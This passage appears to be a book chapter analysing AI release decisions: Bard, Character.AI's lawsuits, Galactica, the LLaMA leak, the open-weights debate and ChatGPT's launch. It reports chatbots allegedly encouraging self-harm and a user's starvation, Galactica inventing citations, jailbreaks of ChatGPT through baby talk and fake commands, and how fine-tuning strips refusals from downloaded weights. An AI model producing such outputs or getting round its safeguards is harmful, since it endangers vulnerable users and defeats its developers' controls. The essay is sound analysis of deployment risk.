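Bloomberg's most serious allegation, as summarised in PC Gamer's *Google employees reportedly begged it not to release 'pathological liar' AI chatbot*, is that Jen Gennai, who led AI governance at Google, overruled a risk evaluation in which her team had warned about Bard's answers. Digital Trends repeats Bloomberg's claims that people who worked on ethics felt "disempowered and demoralized" and that colleagues had told them not to get in the way of the new tools. Two employees said that ethics reviews at Google were almost entirely voluntary outside sensitive areas such as biometrics.

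Google answered that AI ethics remained a top priority, as Futurism's *AI ethics has taken a back seat* reports. The company had also said that it often reassesses the conditions for releasing a product, and that with so much excitement about chatbots, it wanted testers to have Bard even if the chatbot was imperfect. InsideHook's *Google Employees Called AI Chatbot Bard a “Pathological Liar”* notes that other employees considered the safety checks sound and Bard safer than rival chatbots.

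Bloomberg relied on screenshots and on accounts from 18 current and former employees, and unhappy employees are the most likely to talk to a reporter. The overruled evaluation is a more serious concern than the alarming advice about planes, since few people would rely on a chatbot to land one. Google may have had good reasons to reject its reviewers' advice, but it did not publish any, so outsiders could not tell whether Gennai was correcting excessive caution or just clearing the way for release.

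### "If we hold back, others will not"

The obvious defence of Google's reversal is that OpenAI had already released ChatGPT, so people could get false or dangerous advice from a chatbot whatever Google did. Withholding Bard would have protected hardly anyone and left the market to companies that might be less careful.

Google's earlier restraint may have delayed the public release of capable chatbots. Google first described Meena 34 months before ChatGPT appeared and showed LaMDA 18 months before, and in that time no chatbot of similar ability reached a mass audience. By comparison, the staged release of GPT-2 had gained OpenAI only a few months. The 34-month figure overstates the effect of Google's restraint, because Meena was much weaker than ChatGPT, and nobody knows how much sooner OpenAI would have moved if Google had gone first. Still, the claim that "others will not hold back" described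 2021 poorly, since most of the companies that could build such a system were holding back.

By early 2023 the premise was true. But it supports release only under a further condition, which a little arithmetic brings out. Suppose that Bard gives N answers a day, that a share h of them are harmful, that a rival's share is r, and that users would have put a fraction s of the same questions to the rival if Bard did not exist. Then

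added harm = N × (h − s × r)

Suppose, to use invented figures, that Bard gives a million answers a day, that 80% of them would otherwise have come from a rival (s = 80%), and that both chatbots have a 1% error rate. Bard then gives 10,000 harmful answers a day but adds only 2,000, because the rival would have given the other 8,000 anyway. If Bard's error rate is 2%, it adds 12,000. To add none, Bard must get its rate down to 0.8%, which means being safer than the product it replaces. A late entrant that rushes out a worse chatbot therefore cannot use this defence, and Google's employees disagreed about whether Bard was better or worse than its rivals.

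Competition was also a weak reason to rush. It may have justified releasing some chatbot in 2023, but it did not explain why Google could not settle its reviewers' objections first. The public already had ChatGPT, so another month without Bard would have hurt Google but made little difference to users.

Each company can justify a release by pointing to a rival that is about to release, and each will be right, partly because the rival is reasoning the same way. Google announced Bard on the eve of Microsoft's event, and each company could have cited the other. The argument is sound for any one company, but when they all act on it, they have less time for testing than they would choose together. The problem is worse if, as Google's remark about start-ups implies, a large company has to be more careful because it has more to lose. The technology will then tend to reach the public first through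 companies with less at stake.

Google had one good reason to change its mind that was unrelated to market share. By March 2023 the public had been using ChatGPT for more than three months, so Google had evidence it lacked in 2021 of how people treated a chatbot that made mistakes. Three months is long enough to reveal frequent errors, but short for detecting the rare failures and slowly developing dependence that Thoppilan and colleagues had been unable to measure.

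Google's decisions to hold back LaMDA in 2021 and release Bard in 2023 are weak evidence of how much weight it gave to safety. A company that cared only about its advertising revenue would have made the same two decisions, because releasing a chatbot threatened the search business in 2021 and withholding one threatened it in 2023.

### Character.AI

Shazeer and De Freitas got their public release in 2022 through their own company, Character.AI, which let people create and talk to chatbots that played roles such as Socrates or a psychologist. Two years later, Google agreed to a $2.7 billion licensing deal with the company and hired both founders back, according to Dawn (2026).

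In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders, Google and Alphabet over the death of her 14-year-old son. She alleged that he had become emotionally dependent on a Character.AI chatbot with a persona from *Game of Thrones*, and that the app had caused his suicide. *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026) follows the case through the court records. The defendants argued that the First Amendment barred the claims. Google said it had neither made nor distributed the app, and that being an investor and supplier did not make it an accomplice.

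In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway dismissed Alphabet from the case but let most of the claims proceed. She was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech. She also held that its maker could be liable for the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas expressed in it. She gave as examples the alleged lack of age checks and of tools for reporting problems.

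The case never went to trial. Nolan (2026) reported an agreement in principle to settle in January 2026, in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*. According to KEYT, the agreement covered the founders and Google, and the defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. Garcia formally dropped her suit that October. Moen stresses that no court has found any chatbot company liable for a death or an injury.

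Kentucky's attorney general sued the company and its founders in the same month as the settlement. The complaint alleges that the company marketed the app as safe for young people while it exposed them to sexual content and encouraged self-harm, and that some chatbots called themselves therapists (Bot Mutiny, *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows*, 2026). *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (Oberoi, 2026) describes passages from 2025 that became public later, including one in which a chatbot allegedly called a user a "whale" and told them to starve. Oberoi could not reproduce this behaviour in October 2026. The company had added safeguards by then, and AI CERTs dates the largest change, the end of open-ended chat for minors, to November 2025.

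A start-up later released technology similar to LaMDA to millions of people, and the families who sued it alleged self-harm and dependence. Google had worried about both. LaMDA's rules put self-harm first among the dangers, and the paper listed dependence as a harm that its tests could not detect. This close match suggests that Google was right to refuse its two researchers, but does not prove it.

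But Google had refused to release a demonstration for researchers and a feature of Google Assistant, not an app for role-play with invented companions. Age checks could also have reduced the alleged harm without keeping the technology from adults. The lawsuits leave open whether the chatbots caused the harm, which a trial might have tested. According to Kentucky's complaint, Character.AI has more than 20 million monthly users, and in a group that size some people will harm themselves whatever software they use. The record supports a narrower criticism of the founders' choice, that they offered minors a product whose effects on dependence nobody had measured, and that the open-ended version stayed available to minors for about three years.

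The record also suggests that a company cannot contain a technology by declining to sell it. Google kept LaMDA's weights, but the people who knew how to build it left for a company with less to lose. Google might have done better to give them a restricted release in 2021, similar to AI Test Kitchen but a year earlier, though we can only guess whether that would have persuaded them to stay. Instead, Google paid billions for a licence, rehired the men, and ended up among the defendants.

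Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In its announcement, *An Update on Character.ai (2026)*, the company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". The lawsuits alone do not explain the bankruptcy. In a court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company put its high costs first and possible liabilities second. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* also reports that the company attributed its failure to the expense of development.

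The bankruptcy exposes a weakness of hosted access that the earlier cases did not: whoever owns the servers controls the model, and a court can approve the servers' sale. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction (2026)*, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition has bid over $32 million for the platform, including the AI models and users' chat histories. The company says that the buyer will maintain its safety standards and that the sale excludes accounts of users under 18. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that there are 21 million accounts and that state regulators are resisting. The court is due to hear the matter on 7 and 8 December.

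## Galactica, LLaMA and downloadable models

In November 2022 Meta, the owner of Facebook, published the weights of Galactica, a language model for scientists. Nobody has controlled the model since, whereas a buyer of Character.AI's platform would control its models. Meta closed Galactica's public demonstration after two days of criticism but left the weights online. Three months later it offered a new model, LLaMA, only to approved researchers, but somebody leaked it within about a week.

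### OPT-175B: weights by application

Meta had been more careful in May 2022 with OPT-175B, which matched GPT-3 in size and roughly in ability. Anyone could download the smaller versions, but researchers had to apply for the largest, under a licence that forbade commercial use. Meta's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022) argued that unless more researchers had direct access to such models, only rich companies could work on detecting and reducing their harms.

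Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) reported in *OPT* that Meta's model was more likely than GPT-3 to write toxic text, and that prompts that exposed its faults were "trivial to find". They left out the known remedies to copy GPT-3 faithfully, and judged the technology "premature for commercial deployment". They agreed with many critics that it was not ready for use in products, but thought researchers needed the weights to improve it. Sharing the weights also addressed part of the environmental objection in "Stochastic Parrots", because a laboratory that downloads a model does not have to train its own. Training OPT-175B emitted an estimated 75 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with 500 for GPT-3.

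By late July more than 4,500 people and institutions had applied for access to OPT-175B, and Meta (2022) had approved 668 organisations in 49 countries. Staff checked each request by hand and favoured applicants with earlier publications, an institutional email address and a detailed plan. But every approved organisation received a copy of the model. If each had a one in 1,000 chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.999⁶⁶⁸, or about 49%. Apparently none leaked it. The model needed 16 data-centre graphics chips to run, which may have done more than the screening to prevent a leak.

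### What Meta claimed for Galactica

Galactica was meant to help scientists cope with more papers than anyone can read. Meta trained five versions, the largest with 120 billion parameters, on 106 billion word fragments, 83% of them from scientific papers. Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) reported in *Galactica* that the model recalled 68.2% of equations in a test where GPT-3 recalled 49.0%, and that it scored 20.4% on a set of hard mathematics problems, compared with 8.8% for a much larger Google model. They predicted that language models would replace search engines as the way people reach scientific knowledge, and used Galactica to help write the paper.

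The design tested an idea favoured by critics of language models, that developers should choose training data carefully. This seems to have reduced abusive output, since Meta's *GALACTICA 120 B (huge)*, the model's information page, reports much lower toxicity than in other large models. But it did not make the model truthful, and the same page warns that Galactica often invents things and that good academic data "does not prevent this". A model trained on papers learns their style and can use it to describe things that never happened.

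### What users found

The demonstration opened on 15 November. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, asked Galactica about subjects he knew. "In all cases, it was wrong or biased but sounded right and authoritative," he wrote, quoted in Vice's *Facebook pulls its new AI for science because it's broken and terrible*. Some of its citations credited real researchers with papers that did not exist. Researchers who tried Galactica for The Conversation's *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge* found that it used the right technical terms but confused related algorithms. They pointed out that an explanation is of little use if the reader must already be an expert to check it.

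AI Weirdness, a blog about the mistakes of AI systems, tested a smaller version of Galactica using the published weights. The model generated a claim that 28 giraffes had flown on a lunar mission. Its answer to a sensible question about the power of a certain type of laser was about a billion times too high. The laser error is worse because a reader may not notice it and may copy the number.

Other users set out to get offensive text. Greene, in *Meta takes new AI system offline because Twitter users mean*, describes generating research papers on the benefits of antisemitism and of eating crushed glass. A filter meant to prevent offence allowed these but blocked queries for "queer theory", "racism" and "AIDS".

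### Two readings of the closure

Meta took the demonstration down on 17 November, two days after the launch, although many accounts say three. It thanked people for their feedback and said it had "paused" the service. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote on Twitter that it was no longer possible to have fun by "casually misusing" Galactica, and asked, "Happy?"

LeCun defended himself at more length in the comments under a post by the statistician Andrew Gelman, *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can’t handle criticism* (2022). He described Galactica as a research project and a kind of predictive keyboard for scientists. He compared asking it to praise crushed glass and then announcing that it would destroy society to calling for a ban on kitchen knives because people can stab each other with them. He said that most critics had never tried it. Gelman replied that Meta had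 invited people to look for weaknesses and they had found some, and that the critics had no power to shut down anything at Meta.

The knife comparison is a fair response to some of Greene's examples, which he asked for, but it doesn't apply to Black's case, because he used the model as Meta intended and got false statements. LeCun had also encouraged the expectations he later complained about by writing on launch day that Galactica would "generate a paper with relevant references, formulas, and everything". But Greene exaggerated when he called everything Galactica wrote demonstrably wrong. One of Gelman's readers posted an unedited Galactica article on a language-processing technique, and it is largely sound.

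Ross Taylor, who led the project, later accepted part of the blame. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2023), he said his team of eight had been overstretched and had released a demonstration of a base model "without checks", apart from four warnings that it might invent things. In *Interviewing Ross Taylor on LLM reasoning, Llama fine-tuning, Galactica, agents*, he told Lambert that the team had adjusted the demonstration to choose less probable words more often, which improved the prose but made the citations worse. The team had knowingly taken a risk because it wanted to learn quickly what scientists would ask.

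The reason for the closure is still unclear. LeCun said Taylor's team, distraught at the reaction, made the decision without pressure from management. Joelle Pineau, who ran Meta's AI research, told VentureBeat in *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023) that the company wanted to make sure nobody was misled into relying on the model. Taylor told Lambert that the true reasons would astonish people and that he was not sure he could discuss them.

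If Meta was worried about deliberate misuse, it was a mistake to close the website and leave the downloadable weights available. On the website it could have logged requests, corrected the filter or blocked a user, but it could do none of this for the weights. The closure mostly affected curious people without the equipment or skill to run the model themselves. It made more sense as a response to Black's worry that readers would trust false science, because casual users were the most likely to be fooled. In July 2026 the largest version was still on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, with about 700 downloads a month.

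### The LLaMA leak

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, in four sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters. It performed about as well as GPT-3 or better with far fewer parameters, and Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) presented this as a benefit to researchers without large computers. Researchers had to fill in a form to get the weights. When somebody asked LeCun why, he recalled that after Galactica "people threw vitriol at our face".

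About a week later, a user of 4chan, an anonymous forum, posted a link to the whole set. A researcher compared the leaked files with Meta's and found them identical, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. *Runaway LLaMA* reports that people copied the files to other sites, Meta asked for their removal, and LLaMA was soon running on a laptop. The models' small size, which was meant to help poor laboratories, also helped everyone else. Guzman (2023) notes in *Meta’s large language model leak awakens debate* that Vice called the incident the first leak of a major technology company's own AI model.

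The leak of LLaMA's weights shows that a company cannot send a file to many strangers and expect all of them to keep it private. The Decoder's *Meta's LLaMA leak* went too far in suggesting that people who thought responsible deployment had already failed might have a good case. OpenAI had given the public only hosted access to GPT-3, and no leak of GPT-3's weights is known.

In June the senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive (US Senate, 2023). They accepted that open models help research and competition, but they thought Meta should have foreseen the leak and that it appeared to have made no meaningful assessment of the risk. For example, when they asked for a note in which someone pretends to be a person's son and begs for money, LLaMA wrote it but ChatGPT refused.

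The senators could cite little harm after three months. Their examples were people who used LLaMA to automate conversations on the dating app Tinder, and a Stanford chatbot that its makers withdrew because it gave wrong and troubling answers. Their complaint about the missing assessment is stronger, because a company should assess a model's dangers before release, whatever happens afterwards. VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat* reports that Zuckerberg reaffirmed Meta's commitment to open science. In July, after the leak had cost Meta control of LLaMA, the company published Llama 2 for anyone to download and for most commercial uses.

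### Why a developer cannot take the weights back

A model's weights are an ordinary computer file, and a copy works as well as the original. LLaMA spread through BitTorrent, a system in which people who download a file also pass pieces of it to others, so there was no central server to shut down. Meta could ask a website to delete a link, but it could not delete copies on private computers. In practice, it could enforce its licence only against people it could identify and who were worth suing.

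Users can also remove or avoid the safeguards on a downloadable model. Filters and account bans that run on the developer's servers do not come with the file, and users can leave out any filters that do. Developers can train the model to refuse some requests, but this behavior is stored in the weights. Anyone who has the weights can weaken it with further training, usually for a tiny fraction of the original training cost. Training a model to refuse still prevents accidents and discourages lazy users, but it will not stop determined ones.

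A developer also cannot repair copies of a model that people have already downloaded. If the developer finds a fault, it can publish a corrected version, but people who prefer the model with the fault will keep the old one.

### The case for openness

In 2021, when laboratories in the United States, China and South Korea already had models like GPT-3, EleutherAI, the research collective behind GPT-NeoX-20B, explained why it favoured releasing such models. It expected the most dangerous 1% of actors to cause more than 99% of the damage. Because many well-funded organisations were acquiring these models anyway, it thought trying to keep them from the worst actors was futile. It argued that withholding the models would mainly hinder people who wanted to study them, and that a delay would not by itself produce a defence.

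This argument works only if the most dangerous actors are also the richest. That is plausible for state propaganda, but less so for a criminal gang or a terrorist group, which may be very dangerous and still unable to spend millions of dollars on training. With published weights, such a group can use a model it could not have trained itself.

The case for releasing weights so that outsiders can scrutinize models holds regardless of who the bad actors are. Biderman, one of EleutherAI's leaders, told a Senate forum that the decision not to release GPT-3 had held back research on the limits and biases of such models. Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind had already made the same complaint. A researcher with the weights can look at the calculations inside a model, change them and see what happens. The researcher can also repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model, while a company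 may alter or retire a hosted one at any time.

Another reason to release models is to distribute power more widely. EleutherAI wants to ensure that the ability to study these systems is not confined to a few companies. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) lists more practical benefits, including lower costs, less dependence on one supplier, and the option of running a model locally so that private data stays on site. A hospital or a small country can keep using a downloaded model after its maker goes bankrupt or changes its rules, which Character.AI's customers cannot do.

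Basdevant and colleagues also argue that relying on the model alone for safety is not enough, because a model lacks much of the context needed to judge whether a request is harmful. A letter in which a son asks for money is harmless if he sends it himself, but a scammer could send the same letter. Email providers can see where a message comes from and banks can see where the money goes, so they may be better placed to stop the fraud.

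### The case against

Elizabeth Seger and colleagues made the fullest case against openness in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a September 2023 report for the Centre for the Governance of AI. They agreed that openness had served software well and did not object to publishing most models. But they thought the risks of publication could outweigh the benefits for some highly capable models they expected soon, which might give substantial help with, for instance, biological weapons or attacks on infrastructure.

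They mainly argue that open-source software is a poor analogy for downloadable models. When outsiders find a flaw in a program, its maintainers can usually correct a few lines and send everyone an update. Nobody knows how to correct a language model so precisely, and users don't have to install the new version. Some of the dangers also require defences outside computing. If a model helps someone make a pathogen, defenders need vaccines and hospitals, which take years to prepare, so publication may help attackers more because they can act on it sooner.

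Seger and colleagues also argued that developers could get many of the benefits in other ways, by giving auditors and researchers deeper access than the public has, releasing models in stages, and letting more people take part in decisions about them. These measures would allow some scrutiny but provide much less independence, since a company can withdraw the access it grants, and a public consultation does not give a hospital its own copy of a model. The LLaMA leak also suggests that letting approved researchers download a model is unsafe if the model would be dangerous in public.

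### The marginal-risk test

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues thought both sides were arguing with too little evidence. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, published in early 2024, they proposed a way to assess an open model's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds compared with closed models and older tools. Their six-step test can be tried on the senators' example of a letter from someone posing as the recipient's son. The sums of money are invented.

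1. **Identify the threat.** A fraudster downloads a model and uses it to write to parents as their child in trouble.
2. **Establish the existing risk.** People ran this fraud before chatbots existed. Suppose that the fraudster sends 1,000 copies of a standard letter a day and that one recipient in 2,000 pays $2,000. He makes $1,000 a day on average.
3. **Examine existing defences.** Spam filters catch some letters, banks question some payments, and some parents telephone the child. None of this depends on who or what wrote the letter.
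4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** Suppose that letters tailored by a model double the success rate, so that he makes $2,000. With a hosted chatbot he would make $1,500, because the company blocks him half the time. AI has then added $1,000 a day, but the published weights have added only $500.
5. **Ask how easily others can defend against the added risk.** If banks delay first payments to strangers and thereby stop 80% of the losses, the $500 falls to $100.
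6. **State the assumptions.** The result depends on how often the hosted service catches him. If it never does, published weights add nothing. If it always does, they add the full $1,000 before the banks act.

The senators' test covers only part of the fourth step. It showed that one model refused and another did not, but it did not show that anybody lost more money.

Kapoor and colleagues compared earlier studies of misuse with their framework, found most of them incomplete, and concluded that researchers could not yet measure the marginal risk for many threats. But they considered the marginal risk substantial for sexual images of real people made without consent. The senators had also raised that harm, in connection with the image generator Stable Diffusion.

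The test has a weakness when developers apply it one release at a time, because each new model counts as a small addition to a world that already contains the last one. If ten releases in a row each raise total harm by 5%, every developer can truthfully say its own contribution was minor, but total harm will have grown by 63%. A fixed baseline, such as the world before the first of the ten, would show the whole increase, though no single company could then be held responsible for it.

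In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, reached a similar conclusion in a report on open-weight models requested by President Biden. It found too little evidence either to justify restricting the models or to rule out restrictions in future. It advised the government to monitor the risks and be ready to act. Developers were left free to publish, without a standard for deciding when they should not.

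### OpenAI tests the worst case

In August 2025, OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Users could undo the safeguards, so testing the normal version would have revealed little about misuse. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI's researchers acted as attackers and trained the larger model to be as capable as they could make it in biology and computer hacking. They then compared it with other models.

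The altered model did worse than OpenAI's o3, a hosted model that the company had rated below its "high" danger level in both fields. It was at most slightly better than other open-weight models at biology, and no better at hacking. OpenAI cited these results among its reasons for publishing.

OpenAI's study is a much better assessment than anything Meta did for LLaMA, and it tests the version of the model that critics worry about. OpenAI's staff also had more skill and computing power than nearly any criminal. But the study measured the worst they could do in 2025, and people can apply later methods to the weights for as long as copies exist. Like the marginal-risk test, its comparison with other open models relies on a shifting baseline. The study also covered only two extreme dangers, so it doesn't address the case of the false son.

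### Open models in 2026

Companies continue to publish large models. The French company Mistral released the weights of Large 4, which has a trillion parameters, in late October 2026, according to The Next Web. Even at one byte per parameter, such a model needs 13 graphics chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, so most people will use it through somebody else's servers, and whether anyone watches for misuse will depend on the company that runs them. Amazon followed with Ergo on 1 December. The Rundown AI reports that Ergo passed 65% of tasks on Amazon's coding test, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85% at ten times the cost. It also reports that a Chinese open model beat Ergo on two other tests. Amazon can easily defend the release under the marginal-risk test, because a stronger model was already available to download.

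Amazon presents Ergo as an American alternative to Chinese open models, a role Llama used to hold. Meta seems to have moved away from publishing its strongest work. In 2024 Zuckerberg called open-source AI "the path forward", but in July 2025 he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". The company now promotes Muse, an agent that people use through a Meta account.

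Evidence of misuse has also grown since Kapoor and colleagues wrote. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents. According to CyberScoop, the centre found attackers combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and the centre thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

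The finding counts against EleutherAI's expectation that only the best-funded attackers would matter, because people who need a cheap model are not the best funded. It also gives critics of open weights only limited support. Some of the attackers used resold access to models that companies kept on their own servers, and the centre did not say how many of the attacks would have failed without the open models. The centre's confidence in good practice will not reassure organisations that lack it, such as a hospital with old computers and no security staff. Persistent attackers with little money can now afford to target them.

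## ChatGPT and the case for learning from release

OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022, about two weeks after Meta launched Galactica. Unlike Meta, OpenAI kept the model's weights on its own servers, so it could monitor how people used the chatbot and change it. OpenAI had already cited this ability as a reason for release. It argued that nobody can foresee everything people will do with a language model, so a developer learns to control one by letting people use it and correcting the faults they expose.

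### A research preview

The model behind ChatGPT was about as capable as models that software developers had been able to use for almost a year. OpenAI had fine-tuned it from GPT-3.5, an updated GPT-3, partly on conversations in which trainers wrote both sides. The main novelty was a free web page where anyone could chat with it. Expectations inside the company were low. "It couldn't even do arithmetic," Liam Fedus, one of its makers, recalled in The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024).

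In its announcement, OpenAI (2022) called the launch a "research preview" and described two main safeguards. It had used human preferences to train the chatbot to refuse many requests, and a separate filter warned about or blocked some unsafe content. OpenAI admitted that the filter would miss some unsafe content and flag some safe content, and that the chatbot would sometimes follow harmful instructions.

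The first fault OpenAI listed was that ChatGPT wrote plausible nonsense, and it gave three reasons why this was hard to fix. First, the training that rewarded preferred answers had no source of truth to check them against. Second, a model trained to be more cautious also refused questions it could have answered. Third, trainers write sample answers based on what they know, but the best answer for the model depends on what the model has learned. For example, a sample answer that names the capital of Burkina Faso trains a model to recall the name if it has already learned it, but to guess if it has not.

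Heaven (2023) interviewed four of ChatGPT's makers for *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*. Jan Leike said that "everybody at OpenAI" had tried to break the chatbot, as had outside groups. Sandhini Agarwal said that GPT-3.5 also produced all the kinds of unwanted output they found. John Schulman worried most about invented facts, but the team thought it could go ahead with the release if ChatGPT did better than the models already available, and "limited evaluations" suggested that it did.

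This marginal-risk reasoning is sound but incomplete, because the team compared only how often the models went wrong. Schulman said that ChatGPT's advantage was that it was easier to access and use. That meant far more answers, and users whom OpenAI had not vetted as it had vetted GPT-3's first customers. Staff badly underestimated the number of users. In a passage from The Atlantic that Willison (2023) quotes, an employee describes a betting pool on how many people would use ChatGPT in the first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but ChatGPT reached a million users in five days. Three years later, OpenAI reported about 800 million weekly users.

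### What the board knew

A non-profit board controlled OpenAI, and its outside directors did not know that ChatGPT's launch was coming, though the three company executives on the board did. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University and a director from 2021 to 2023, first said so publicly in a podcast (Fortune, 2024). She repeated it under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, in video testimony shown to an Oakland jury in May 2026.

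Accounts of how Toner learned of ChatGPT's launch differ slightly, though they could both be true. Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) reports that the directors learned of it from social media. Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial* reports that Toner heard of it after an employee asked another director whether the board knew. Shivon Zilis, another former director, told the court that the board "voiced extreme concern", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*.

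Neither witness is neutral, since Toner later voted to dismiss Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Zilis works for Musk and has four children with him. But their accounts agree, and *OpenAI Helen Toner Speaks*, a commentary on the podcast, makes the charge more credible by narrowing it. It says Altman kept the launch from the board but did not lie about it. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reports that the judge dismissed Musk's claims after the jury sided with OpenAI. The case was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, so the verdict does not settle whether Altman should have told the board.

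The omission may have been innocent, since people who thought they were putting a new front end on a year-old model may not have seen the launch as a matter for the board. The Atlantic reported that many employees, including some who worked on safety, did not realise the launch had happened, which is hard to reconcile with Leike's "everybody". Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT* describes other employees who feared that the company was rushing out something unfinished, and says that Altman went ahead partly to beat a competitor.

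According to Local News Matters (2026), Toner testified that OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo, a revision of GPT-4, in November 2023 without a review by the Deployment Safety Board, a panel that OpenAI and Microsoft had set up to assess risky models. Altman told the directors that the model did not need one. If he believed this, the episode shows a weakness in releasing models gradually, because each step can seem too small to need a review.

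### The argument for iterative deployment

OpenAI had argued for learning from release since at least March 2022, when its *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reported that releasing models had taught it far more about misuse than research alone could have. The company had prepared for political disinformation but instead found people using GPT-3 to advertise dubious medical products and act out racist fantasies. It concluded that laboratory tests reflect what testers fear and miss what users will actually do. Such tests are also too small to catch the rarest failures, which often appear only when millions of people use a model.

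OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023, contains the other two parts of the argument. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is OpenAI's term for systems generally smarter than people.) One is that society adapts better to gradual change than to sudden change, because people and governments have time to see what is happening and make rules. The other is that mistakes do less harm while models are weak. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* quotes the company's wish to avoid "one shot to get it right" situations, in which the first serious failure comes from a very powerful system.

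This is the best general argument for releasing a model that its developer cannot fully control. It assumes that control is incomplete, and OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models* had conceded that no amount of prevention can always eliminate unintended harm. But the argument works only under three conditions, each of which can fail separately: the developer can see the harm, the harm can be undone, and corrections arrive before much more of it happens.

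The case for learning from release also supports widening access in steps. A developer could admit 10,000 people, then 100,000, then a million, and review the results at each step. OpenAI instead tested earlier versions of ChatGPT with a small group and then opened the chatbot to everyone at once.

ChatGPT's launch gave mixed support to the claim about gradual change. Very few people had noticed GPT-3.5 in the months when only software developers could use it, so hosted access for businesses had done little to prepare society. The public chatbot did a great deal, which counts in OpenAI's favour. But gaining a million users in five days is hardly gradual, and the launch led Google to speed up its own reviews, which shows that a release one company considers a small step can push its rivals to make much bigger changes.

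OpenAI said it might stop. *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"* quotes the company's promise to "significantly change our plans" if the balance of benefits and harms shifted. OpenAI did not say how large a shift would be enough or who would measure it.

### The critics of December 2022

Abeba Birhane and Deborah Raji, researchers who study the harms of AI systems, agreed with more of this than one might expect. In their essay for *WIRED* they called it crucial to let a diverse range of people try out a model, because that is how its weaknesses come to light. They objected to how companies divided the work and the blame. When ChatGPT produced racist and misogynist text, Altman asked users to help improve it. Birhane and Raji described this as unpaid labour that falls mostly on the people whom the text insults, and said that builders should do the documenting and data-cleaning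 themselves before release. (OpenAI did run a feedback contest, with prizes of up to $500 in credits for its own service.)

They also thought the faults were already known. Google had used its language model BERT to improve its search engine, and when someone searched for what to do about a seizure, it presented a list of things not to do as advice. Researchers had shown years earlier that such models handled the word "not" badly. If a company already knows about a fault, it can hardly justify a release by the need to discover it. The makers of ChatGPT are open to this criticism, since Leike told Heaven that they had known jailbreaks were possible. He answered that nobody could tell beforehand which problems would matter most.

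Birhane and Raji concluded that a system does not deserve widespread release if it cannot meet the expectations of the people it is most likely to harm. This standard puts the burden of proof on the developer, but it would be hard to apply because the people most at risk may disagree with each other, and some may want the product.

The psychologist Gary Marcus worried about harm to people who would never use the chatbot. In *AI's Jurassic Park moment*, he observed that the systems were unreliable, could automatically produce false text on a huge scale, and cost almost nothing to run. Russian troll farms had spent more than a million dollars a month during the 2016 American election, while a custom-trained language model now cost under $500,000 to own outright. Errors would not deter propagandists trying to create confusion, because volume matters more than consistency for that purpose. Marcus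 thought society was "almost certain" to be overrun by misinformation.

He named Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, as the first sign of the wave. It had just banned answers written with ChatGPT because too many were wrong. He thought the technology could no longer be stopped, so he did not ask OpenAI to withdraw the chatbot. He wanted websites to remove misleading machine-written text and governments to treat malicious mass misinformation somewhat like libel. He also wanted stricter checks on who was behind an account and a new kind of AI that could verify facts.

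Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, considered offensive text a minor matter but was alarmed that "the world's leading AI companies cannot control their AIs". Some of the most talented people in the field had tried hard to stop ChatGPT from saying certain things, but within days users were getting round the restrictions with baby talk, coded text and fake computer commands. He guessed that OpenAI had opened the chatbot to the public "to use us as free labor" in finding its failures.

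Alexander expected this to work for a while. He had studied an experiment in which Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, needed some 6,000 examples of failure to halve the failure rate of a story-writing model. Suppose, as he tentatively did, that every further 6,000 would halve it again. ChatGPT's audience grew about 800-fold between its first week and late 2025. To keep the daily number of failures level, OpenAI would have had to halve the rate nearly ten times, which takes about 58,000 examples:

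800 ≈ 2^9.64, and 9.64 × 6,000 ≈ 58,000

A company with hundreds of millions of users can collect that many. But this calculation favors OpenAI, because the remaining failures become harder to find and it counts only those that somebody notices.

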